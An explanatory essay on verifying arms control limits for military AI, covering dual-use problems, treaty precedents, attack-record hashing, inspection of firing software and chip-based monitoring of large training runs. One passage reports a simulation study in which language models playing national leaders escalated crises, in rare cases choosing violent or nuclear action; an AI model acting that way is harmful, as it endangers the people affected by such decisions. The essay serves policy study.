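# Verifying arms control agreements on military AI

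## Why limits on military AI are hard to verify

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may develop, hold or use. Governments have made such agreements on weapons such as warships, nuclear missiles and poison gas. For more than a decade, diplomats have discussed whether to make one on military artificial intelligence, meaning software that finds targets, steers drones or advises commanders. The talks have focused on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

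An agreement of this kind is worth little to a state that cannot tell whether its rivals are keeping it. Verification means gathering and judging information in order to decide that question. (Computer scientists use the same word for showing that software behaves as specified, which is a separate task.)

Verification can be adequate without catching every violation. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Nitze considered verification good enough if a state could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively", and so deny the violator its benefit. Under this standard, a few hidden weapons may go undetected if they would not affect the outcome of a war, but a method that exposes cheating only after the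 cheater has won is inadequate. Mittelsteadt adds the more modest aim of discouraging violations, since even an inspection that might miss a violation can deter a state that is unsure of escaping notice.

### What a missile inspector could measure

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good example of physical verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), experts built a radiation detector that could tell them apart without much disruption to the missile unit. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, and the two types carried their warheads in different configurations,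 so each had a different neutron signature.

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, stress that this was a physical measurement, which trained people could check independently against an objective standard. The result also remained valid, since a missile identified as an SS-25 would still be an SS-25 the next day. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI systems offer nothing comparable to measure.

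### Dual use, copying and invisibility

Most technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. With AI, the same file can serve both. That file contains the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model does. Wan, Tefera and colleagues point out in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that a military can use a model built for logistics or surveillance for targeting, and that a developer can build an autonomous weapon on civilian hardware. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to bring the most capable commercial models into military tools. An inspector who finds a powerful model running on a hall full of AI chips therefore doesn't have evidence of a violation, because a bank might own the same system. Finding the model on a military network isn't evidence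 either, if the agreement allows armies to use AI for logistics.

Even if an inspector can establish that a particular weapon complies, the finding may soon be out of date, because a technician can load different weights and code into the weapon after the inspectors leave. Mittelsteadt therefore distinguishes inspection, which establishes what software the weapon contained that day, from sustained verification, which has to show that nobody has altered it since. Destroying a file, unlike destroying a missile, also proves little, because anyone who had the file may have kept a copy on another machine. These conditions make Nitze's demand for timely detection very hard to meet. Altering one drone is not militarily significant, but sending the same update to several thousand overnight might be, and the warning time would be only as long as the update took to send.

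Even close inspection of a system may reveal little about whether it uses AI. Mittelsteadt observes that no standard set of parts makes a machine an AI system and that running software leaves no visible marker, so it can be difficult to determine whether a human or a program controls a given function. A drone whose attacks a human orders remotely may be the same aircraft as an autonomous one, with different software. Reading the software is of limited help, because machine learning produces programs that work but that, in Mittelsteadt's judgement, even the most talented engineers cannot decipher.

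If an inspector tests a system instead of reading it, rare but important behaviour may not occur in the tests the inspector gets to watch. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national decision-makers in simulated international crises. All five escalated at the outset. In some runs the escalation was sudden and hard to predict, and in rare cases most of the models chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are long out of date, and a simulated crisis differs from a real command post, but an inspector would face the same difficulty with any generation of model.

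The natural remedy would be to look inside the model and find out why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability attempts this by breaking a neural network down into components and concepts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz argue that it cannot yet supply evidence for arms control, because its methods are not mature enough for experts across the field to accept their results as conclusive. Disagreement among experts does more harm in arms control than in a laboratory, because a state that accuses another of cheating has to persuade governments that would rather not believe it, over the objections of the accused state's own specialists. If specialists already dispute what a given pattern inside a model means, the accusing state is unlikely to persuade them.

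An interpretability test may not have to satisfy every expert. The parties to the INF Treaty needed only a procedure that they both accepted, and two governments could conceivably agree on an interpretability test in the same way. They would still have to give each other access to the model weights to run it.

### Detection against disclosure

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general form of that last difficulty in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement must give each side enough information to detect violations, but not so much that it exposes deeper weaknesses to an adversary. If the least access that would reveal a significant violation is more than the inspected state can safely allow, no inspection scheme will work, however much both sides want the agreement.

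Three years later, in *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argued that two properties of a technology move the floor and the ceiling. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on physical characteristics, whether military and civilian versions come out of the same development process, how states deploy them, and how fast one converts into the other. Low distinguishability raises the floor. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration lowers the ceiling, because an inspector who examines one item also learns about everything that shares its technology or sits beside it. Vaynman and Volpe then classified 24 weapons technologies, some in more than one period, and compared the classification with what states had managed to agree. The clearer cases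 follow.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology until 1970 | Agreements, with various means of verification |
| Low | Low | Nuclear technology; long-range rockets before 1970 | Intrusive inspection of nuclear plants; no deal on rockets |
| High | High | Warships, combat aircraft | Agreements that states checked through their own intelligence or restricted inspections |
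| Low | High | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; space technology since 1970 | No agreement |

Limits on ballistic missiles became easier to verify as military and space rockets diverged. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military one, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew on liquid fuel from well-known sites, so American analysts could tell them apart from a distance. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and agreements on missile numbers followed.

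Limits on anti-satellite weapons were hard to verify because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, and then struggled to think of any provision that would let the Soviets confirm that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because systems with other missions had inherent anti-satellite capabilities, and that inspections would disclose information at an unacceptable risk. Inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would have revealed more than the United States was willing to disclose.

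Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to go the way of space technology. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone", and they place AI in it. Whatever distinguishes a military AI system from a civilian one will probably lie buried in its software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But AI is also on its way into a great many other military systems and commercial products, and a state that reveals its algorithms for one purpose may give away weaknesses in all of them. Mittelsteadt describes the same bind from an engineer's side. Many experts hold that an inspector must see all of a weapon's software, since any unexamined part could conceal a program that controls its fire, and no military is likely to agree to that. (His own proposal is to open only selected subsystems.)

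The placement is a forecast, because AI is not among the 24 technologies in the data. The rocket case suggests that a technology's military and civilian forms can become easier to tell apart as they diverge. Vaynman and Volpe allow that distinct military uses of AI may emerge. They doubt this would help much, because an outsider would still have to look inside the systems to see the difference, whereas a missile silo could always be recognized from the outside.

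### The Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent

Biological weapons are probably the closest historical parallel. The agents are microscopic, much of the equipment is ordinary laboratory equipment, and the technology has spread through the civilian economy since the rise of molecular biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s bans the weapons outright but has no verification protocol. States tried to add one, but major powers blocked it in 2001. Wan, Tefera and colleagues fear that military AI will follow the same path, with states signing a treaty that relies on voluntary self-reporting and has no verification.

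The technology seems only partly responsible for this difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology and post-1953 biological technology identically. In both, military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and the technology is niche in the armed forces but widespread in civilian industry. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection regime, with limits that industry obtained to protect its trade secrets, while the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Something other than these shared characteristics must explain the difference.

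Using Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification intensity of 31 agreements from 0 to 100 in *Trust but Quantify*. The score reflects factors such as the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and whether inspections happen automatically. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms, scored highest at 58.69. The INF Treaty scored 53.74 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than the rest, but there were many exceptions. The Open Skies Treaty, which provides for observation flights, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average. Wan, Miars and colleagues conclude that political conditions at the time of negotiation explain the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does. The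 most thorough regimes were mostly bilateral ones between Washington and Moscow, where both sides had the same incentive and ability to insist on inspections.

The scores deserve some caution because they came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and the group chose the weights itself. None of the six components measures politics, so the scoring could not test the political explanation, which is an interpretation of the exceptions. Still, the contrast between chemical and biological weapons also suggests a political explanation.

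If verification depends mainly on politics, now is a poor time to begin. Of the 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 that Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined, nearly 40% have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

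### Rules on use, on weapons and on training

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and battlefield use is easier for others to observe. Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone, managing what states do with them rather than what they own. Whether limits on military AI can be verified may therefore depend on which rule is meant.

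A rule may govern how force is used, for instance by requiring that a human approve every attack. Compliance then depends on what happened in particular attacks, and the evidence would be their observed effects and records of who ordered what. Verifying such a rule does not require general access to a state's software. The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe concede, is that others can respond only after the damage is done. This seems to fail Nitze's standard, though perhaps not always. If the advantage of breaking the rule builds up over months of fighting, detecting the first few violations could still be early enough.

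A state could breach a ban on weapons that are *able* to attack without human approval even if it never fired them. Attack records would not reveal such a breach, so the evidence would have to come from the weapon's hardware and code. This is difficult because the weapon's functions may not be visible to inspectors, and a software update could change them overnight.

Governments could also restrict which models anyone may train. Some proposals would monitor computing instead of weapons, because training the largest models takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects kept in buildings. A limit on training could give the earliest warning, but it would reveal the least about military purpose, because a model for planning air strikes and one for planning deliveries may look the same during training. A targeting program small enough to run aboard a drone may need too little computing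 to attract notice.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

Governments have not yet agreed on any of these rules for autonomous weapons. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024, a group of government experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a future instrument. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September (UN transcript). Reuters (2026) reported that Russia and the United States had opposed new binding rules throughout, arguing that existing law is sufficient.

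At a review conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from the standpoint of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that a clear majority at first backed a legally binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the outcome as two more years of discussion with no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", while the International Committee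 of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

According to Løvold, the disputed wording concerned legal force and prohibitions, not inspection. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Because this definition is based on capability, verifying a prohibition that used it would require the evidence that is hardest to obtain from outside a machine. Box V of the text lists measures to improve users' understanding of how their systems function, which Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed as a component of meaningful human control. These measures concern a state's own forces and give other states nothing to check. Whether an eventual instrument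 will provide for verification remains open, since the November decision fixed neither its content nor its legal status.

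## Inspecting weapons and attack records instead of code

A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which is secret and easy to change. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, therefore considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a remotely operated drone cannot attack autonomously.

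Several proposals would therefore have inspectors examine the outside of the weapon, the small part of its software that fires it, or records of the attacks it has made, instead of reading all the code.

### Limits on visible features

The easiest rule to verify would be a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, whether a person or a machine chooses their targets. Inspectors would look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points, the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons. Altmann's models for verification are the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), now defunct, and the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules among European and North American states. Under these agreements, states declared the weapons they held to each other, including photographs of each type and, for tanks, the gun calibre and unladen weight. Inspectors also visited bases and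 observed manoeuvres.

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, propose the same approach for any feature that is easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance or payload. If governments fear swarms of small anti-personnel drones, they could prohibit all weaponised small drones rather than only the "smart" ones. Negotiators of several Cold War treaties were worried about nuclear warheads but limited whole classes of missile, because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

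But such a rule also takes away weapons that states want to keep. About 40 countries own armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give these up soon. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) reports that Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones. Visible features are also a poor guide to what a small drone can do, since a soldier can fix a grenade to one built to carry a camera. Limits on size or payload seem more workable for large aircraft and ships, which are fewer and harder to convert.

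Altmann would keep the declarations and base inspections even under a treaty that allowed remotely operated weapons, and would add each weapon's size to the declared data. He would prefer to have an international body carry out the inspections, as one does for chemical weapons, rather than have states inspect each other. Inspectors would know which weapons to expect at a base and could spot an undeclared type, but these measures could not show who decides to fire.

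### Opening only the part that fires

A drone's software consists of separate programs for navigation, communications, firing and other functions, which an operating system coordinates. An inspector who wants to know whether a human controls the firing doesn't need to see how the drone manages its fuel. Mittelsteadt would therefore divide the drone into "verification zones", which the owner opens to inspectors, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. He expects states to keep the operating system closed. Inspectors can't see into a quarantine zone, so they assume that it contains AI.

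In his worked example, an inspector has to verify that a military drone cannot use force without a human decision. The system that releases the weapons becomes a verification zone. The inspector checks that it contains no AI, then traces every route by which instructions can reach it. If an instruction can arrive from a quarantine zone, the inspector cannot verify the drone, because an AI in that zone might have sent it. If instructions can come only from another open zone without AI, the drone passes.

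All instructions to the release system would go through a checkpoint, a program that accepts commands only from approved sources and is short enough for an inspector to read fairly easily. The checkpoint could also accept only some commands from a source, so a navigation AI might be allowed to supply target coordinates but not an order to fire. Engineers could also leave out any wiring between the AI and the weapon.

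The operator's order is the difficult part of this example. It arrives by radio and would normally pass through communications software and the operating system before it reaches the weapon. If inspectors following Mittelsteadt's rule cannot examine that software, they have to assume that an AI could have issued the order. To address this, the operator's console could sign each order with a secret key that the drone does not hold, so that the checkpoint could reject anything unsigned. But the signature would show only that the order came from the console, where a program could be issuing the orders, so inspectors would have to examine the console too.

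Mittelsteadt accepts that existing weapons are probably too interconnected for these zones, and he expects states to introduce the zones gradually, as they develop new weapons. He also concedes that a checkpoint could slow a weapon down and that opening its code would make it more vulnerable to hackers.

Mittelsteadt would use a hash to check whether anyone has altered the software since an inspection. A hash is a short code computed from a file. It changes if the file changes and does not reveal the file's contents. One common hash function turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. The inspector would hash the open code and compare the result with a new hash at the next visit. A device on the drone could also compute the hash at intervals and transmit it.

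Inspectors can't tell from a changed hash whether someone has added a hidden targeting program or fixed a bug, so every legitimate update would require another inspection. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an ordinary improvement, loaded just before a conflict, could trigger an alert and lead other states to assume cheating. They suggest building the permitted code into hardware, such as read-only memory, so that changing it would mean replacing a part. An unchanged hash isn't conclusive either, because a cheat could store the approved code where the device reads it and run something else from another chip.

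Mittelsteadt also proposes a sensor that would learn the pattern of electromagnetic radiation a drone's electronics emit while running approved code, and report any deviation. Researchers have used this method to detect malware more than 99% of the time. However, worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can alter the emissions, and a drone in war will face a lot of jamming.

### Searching for AI processors

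In Mittelsteadt's least intrusive check, inspectors would not examine code. They would look inside the drone for processors designed to run AI, which are similar to the AI chips in data centres but smaller. If the firing system has no such processor and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it. In 2021, Mittelsteadt expected these processors to become standard in autonomous weapons because they run AI much faster than ordinary ones, except in small drones, where an ordinary processor might be enough. He recommended the search only as a first check.

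The war in Ukraine has since provided some evidence on how well this would work. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian officials who examined the wreckage found an Nvidia minicomputer in place of an antenna, according to Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article. The article cites a New York Times analysis that called the attack the first recorded Russian use of a fully autonomous, AI-powered attack drone. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the computer as a Jetson Orin module and the drone as a Molniya, which its operators had sent towards a chosen area. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the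 module in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

An inspector searching for AI processors would have noticed this one, but the same hardware could just as well be in a drone that a treaty allows. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both use semi-autonomous drones that recognise targets and guide themselves towards them. A human may still have chosen the target, so Kallenborn does not treat an AI processor as conclusive evidence of an autonomous weapon.

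Kallenborn treats the absence of one as strong evidence that a weapon lacks autonomy, which conflicts with Mittelsteadt's exception for small drones. Mittelsteadt's view seems safer here, because Kallenborn himself observes that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves.

The missing antenna was better evidence than the processor. Gubrud (2014) argues in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a weapon with neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator is presumably meant to act autonomously. Having a link does not rule out autonomy, however, so a state that expected inspections could fit an antenna and not use it. The code was also informative. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found the module unencrypted, with its object-recognition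 software still readable. They could hardly rely on that next time, since military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, as Kallenborn notes.

Recent developments weaken one of Altmann's arguments for a ban. In 2024 he wrote that autonomous weapons able to search an area for targets did not yet exist, so armed forces would not have to give up anything they relied on. He noted that early models might have been used in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a drone that selects its own targets (Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*). *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports a Ukrainian developer's statement that fully autonomous drones found and struck people in a test in about 2024.

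Before the July strike, Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew the opposite conclusion from more than a dozen interviews. McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. A ban could probably still come before mass deployment, though not before the first of these weapons.

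### Following one attack through its records

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking how a weapon has been used, because no inspection can rule out an autonomous mode. The proposed treaty would require an accountable human to select the target and order the attack every time a remotely operated weapon fires. States would record each attack, and an international treaty body could ask for the recordings later. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some additions.

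Suppose that an operator sees a truck on the console and orders a drone to fire a missile at it.

1. The control station records the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording starts just before the operator selects the truck and ends shortly after the order to fire. The state keeps it in a "black box".
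2. A "glass box" at the console, so called because its hardware and software are open to examination, computes a hash of the recording. It stores the hash with the time of the order, say 14:03:20.
3. The drone records the launch at 14:03:21. A glass box on board stores that time and a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Immediately after the launch, the console sends its hash and time stamp over the radio link, and the drone's glass box stores them too.
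5. Inspectors collect the hashes on periodic visits and check that the glass boxes work. Alternatively, the state puts the hashes on a server from which the treaty body can download them.
6. Months later, the treaty body selects this attack and requests the original data. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

Altmann rejects live monitoring because it could hamper military operations and give an enemy useful intelligence. The hashes don't carry this risk, because anyone who stole the treaty body's whole collection would learn nothing about the attacks.

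If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recordings since the glass boxes processed them. The time stamps show that the order preceded the launch, and the console's hash on the drone shows that the console and drone had a working link at about that time. A state therefore could not let a drone attack by itself and then invent an operator when the treaty body asked questions.

A state could, however, fake an operator during an attack. A glass box would hash a staged recording the same way as a real one. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is "difficult" to prove that a particular person gave a command. They suggest that the operator and commander each carry a physical key that the weapon needs to work, though either could lend their key to someone else. In 2024 Altmann still listed possible methods of cheating among the subjects researchers needed to study.

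A genuine recording also may not show that the operator exercised any judgement. Someone who approves every target a computer suggests will produce the same hashes as someone who studies each one. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that commanders under pressure often do what the AI suggests (Dominican Republic Post). Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. The recordings would give reviewers some evidence by showing what was on the screen and for how long. An operator who approved forty targets in two minutes would be hard to defend, but if the operator looked at each one for half a minute, reviewers might not be able to tell whether they were thinking or merely waiting.

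The largest gap is that a hash can't reveal an attack that nobody recorded. Random checks work well for recorded attacks. If 1% of them lacked proper human control and the recordings showed it, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. But it would miss any attacks by a drone whose glass box someone had switched off, or by a drone the state had never registered.

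For those, the treaty body would need evidence from outside the system. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. He would also treat some tactics as suspicious, such as reactions too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Kallenborn cautions that large numbers of drones may be following pre-programmed routes, which arms controllers have not objected to. He suggests recovering wreckage and examining flight logs, video and components.

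Once outside evidence establishes that an attack took place, a missing record counts against the state that carried out the attack. Investigators would not have needed to prove what the Zaporizhzhia drone's software did, because the drone had no antenna and could not have received a hash from a console. They would still have had to prove whose drone it was. Ukraine examined the wreckage, but it was a party to the war, so a treaty body would presumably want to do its own examination.

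### Jamming, destroyed drones and delay

The records depend on a radio link, and each army in Ukraine tries to jam the other's links. Many newer drones therefore switch to autonomous functions and stay locked on their target when jamming starts, according to *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, an Associated Press report published by NDTV. If an operator selects a tank and the drone finishes the attack after losing the link, the console will have a complete recording of a human decision. But the drone will never receive the console's hash, so the treaty body will be unable to confirm that the drone hit the tank the operator chose.

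Gubrud and Altmann's paper implies that an operator must refuse to use any system that does not give the operator positive control over selecting and engaging targets. This would keep the records intact, but it would also let an enemy disarm the side that obeyed the treaty by jamming its communications. Fibre-optic cable would partly solve this problem because nobody can jam it. Drones on such cables can strike up to 30 km from the front line, according to *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, an opinion article in Arab News. Longer-range drones would still need radio.

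Drones that destroy themselves in the attack present another problem because they also destroy the glass box. Altmann would have the drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and the station would compute and store both hashes. The records would survive, but all of them would come from equipment at the station, so inspectors would have no separate record from the weapon to compare. The communication link would also have to work until just before the attack. Altmann says that rules for such weapons still need to be worked out. This gap is serious because one-way attack drones are among the main weapons of the war that has done most to spread autonomy.

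Verification would also be delayed, which Altmann expects to last months but probably not much more than a year. A state could use autonomous weapons to fight and win a short war before anyone asked for a recording, so the method would fail Nitze's test of detecting a violation in time to respond. Gubrud replies that the prospect of an investigation should be enough to deter states from using the weapons. That is more plausible for a government that expects to need its reputation after the war than for one that believes it is fighting for survival.

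Gubrud and Altmann also argued that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which a state would find hard to hide. This may be true of large and complex systems, but the Molniya carried a commercial computer, and the Ukrainian test of about 2024 became widely known only when the developer described it two years later.

Altmann thinks the cost would be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and the hashing software is widely used. He sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. But states could try the method before agreeing on a treaty. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes, and a state accused of an autonomous attack could release its recording and ask the intermediary to confirm that it was authentic.

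## Shavit's proposal to monitor the chips that train large models

A rule on training would apply before there were any weapons or attacks to inspect. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of AI chips (specialised data-centre processors) for weeks or months.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how inspectors could use chips to check whether developers follow rules on training large models. A rule might limit training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), or restrict the training data or the model's performance on certain tests. Shavit, then at Harvard University, wanted a system that would work even against government hackers, while leaving personal computers alone and keeping developers' models and data secret.

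### From a chip's memory to a training record

A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds part of the weights, which change at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copies that part of the weights to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of this snapshot and stores it where the owner can't alter it. Because the timing is random, the owner can't swap in harmless weights beforehand, and weights substituted later wouldn't match the hash. The chip would run only firmware signed by its manufacturer, so the owner couldn't install a version that logs nothing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

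Inspectors can't learn anything about a training run from a hash of part of the resulting model. The owner must therefore keep a transcript of each run, consisting of the settings, the training data in the order the model received them, and copies of the weights saved during training. The owner has to supply the matching transcript for every hash that inspectors collect, including those from small runs, because inspectors can't tell from part of a model whether the whole model was small or huge.

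The owner might hand over a false transcript, so inspectors would check that it would have produced the logged weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they would repeat only some segments, starting from one saved copy of the weights and confirming that training on the listed data produces the next. They would do this on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Inspectors would learn whether the transcript passed and whether the run followed the rule, but would not see the data or the weights.

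Monitoring known chips would not help if the owner had a second, secret stock. Shavit proposed that an international consortium register each chip at the factory and track it to its final owner and through any resale. He thought this was workable because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips.

The chips could in principle report their hashes remotely, and Shavit thinks that might deter most owners from cheating. A state is harder to deter because it has unlimited physical access to its chips, and hardware specialists generally accept that such access is enough to defeat a chip's protections. Few people have the necessary skill, but a government could recruit some of them. An interviewee in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

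Most attacks on hardware damage the chip, so an inspector who examines the chip can find tampering that a remote report would not show. The inspector would also read the stored hashes and check the serial number against the register to confirm that the owner had not secretly sold the chip. A state that did not want inspectors in its data centres could send the selected servers to a neutral site.

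Physical inspection might still miss a backdoor that the manufacturer built in. Shavit does not solve this problem, though he recommends that chip designers use security components with published designs. The risk of a backdoor could be a serious obstacle to an agreement between rival countries if a company in one designs the other's chips.

### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

A single incriminating hash exposes a whole run, so inspectors need only a random sample of chips. Shavit calculates the sample for each monitoring period as:

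s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · Tm/T

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the size of training run, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day.
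- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, and the rule applies to training runs above 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company spreads a forbidden run over 365 days. Each chip takes one snapshot every 10 days on average, the monitoring period is 30 days, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the run.

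The run needs at least H/(aT), or about 314 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314% chance of being one of them. A chip has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of taking at least one snapshot in 30 days. One inspection therefore has a 0.298% chance of finding evidence. After 771 inspections, the chance of having found none falls to 10%. Spread over the year, that is about 63 chips every 30 days.

Larger runs occupy more chips and are easier to catch, as Shavit's figures for two existing language models and two projected ones show.

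| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion weights | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

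A cheat could use fewer chips for longer, but each chip would then face more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that stretching a training run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, while using more chips for a shorter time raises it. Several companies could also try to avoid detection by pooling their chips so that each contributed very few, and a government might order them to. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner to address this.

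The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H FLOP. A snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could legally have stopped there, and a run that ends just above H leaves almost no time for an incriminating snapshot. Inspectors could put half the legal limit into the formula, but this would require roughly twice as many inspections. They would have to use an even lower figure to catch a run before it was complete. Otherwise they might learn of the violation up to a month after the state had begun using the model, which could be too late by Nitze's standard.

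For worldwide monitoring, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a current count of 20.2 million chips, which would raise the figure to about 470 inspectors if Shavit's other assumptions held. An organisation of that size would still be modest, but the estimate does not include the work of checking the transcripts.

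### What the monitoring would miss

Shavit acknowledges that, when he wrote, companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Anyone who gathered enough of these chips could train a model unobserved, so inspectors can reliably detect only training runs larger than they could support.

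Exemptions may leave a larger gap. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to tell these from training, so some chips would need an exemption. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner agreed to have monitored, and a state planning a violation would presumably use the others. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* may offer a way to narrow this gap. It argues that running finished models naturally has a property called compartmentalisation, which frontier training necessarily lacks, and proposes protocols that would let inspectors check for this property without seeing confidential information.

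A missed run would also be difficult to undo, since copies of the weights could spread undetected and run on consumer hardware.

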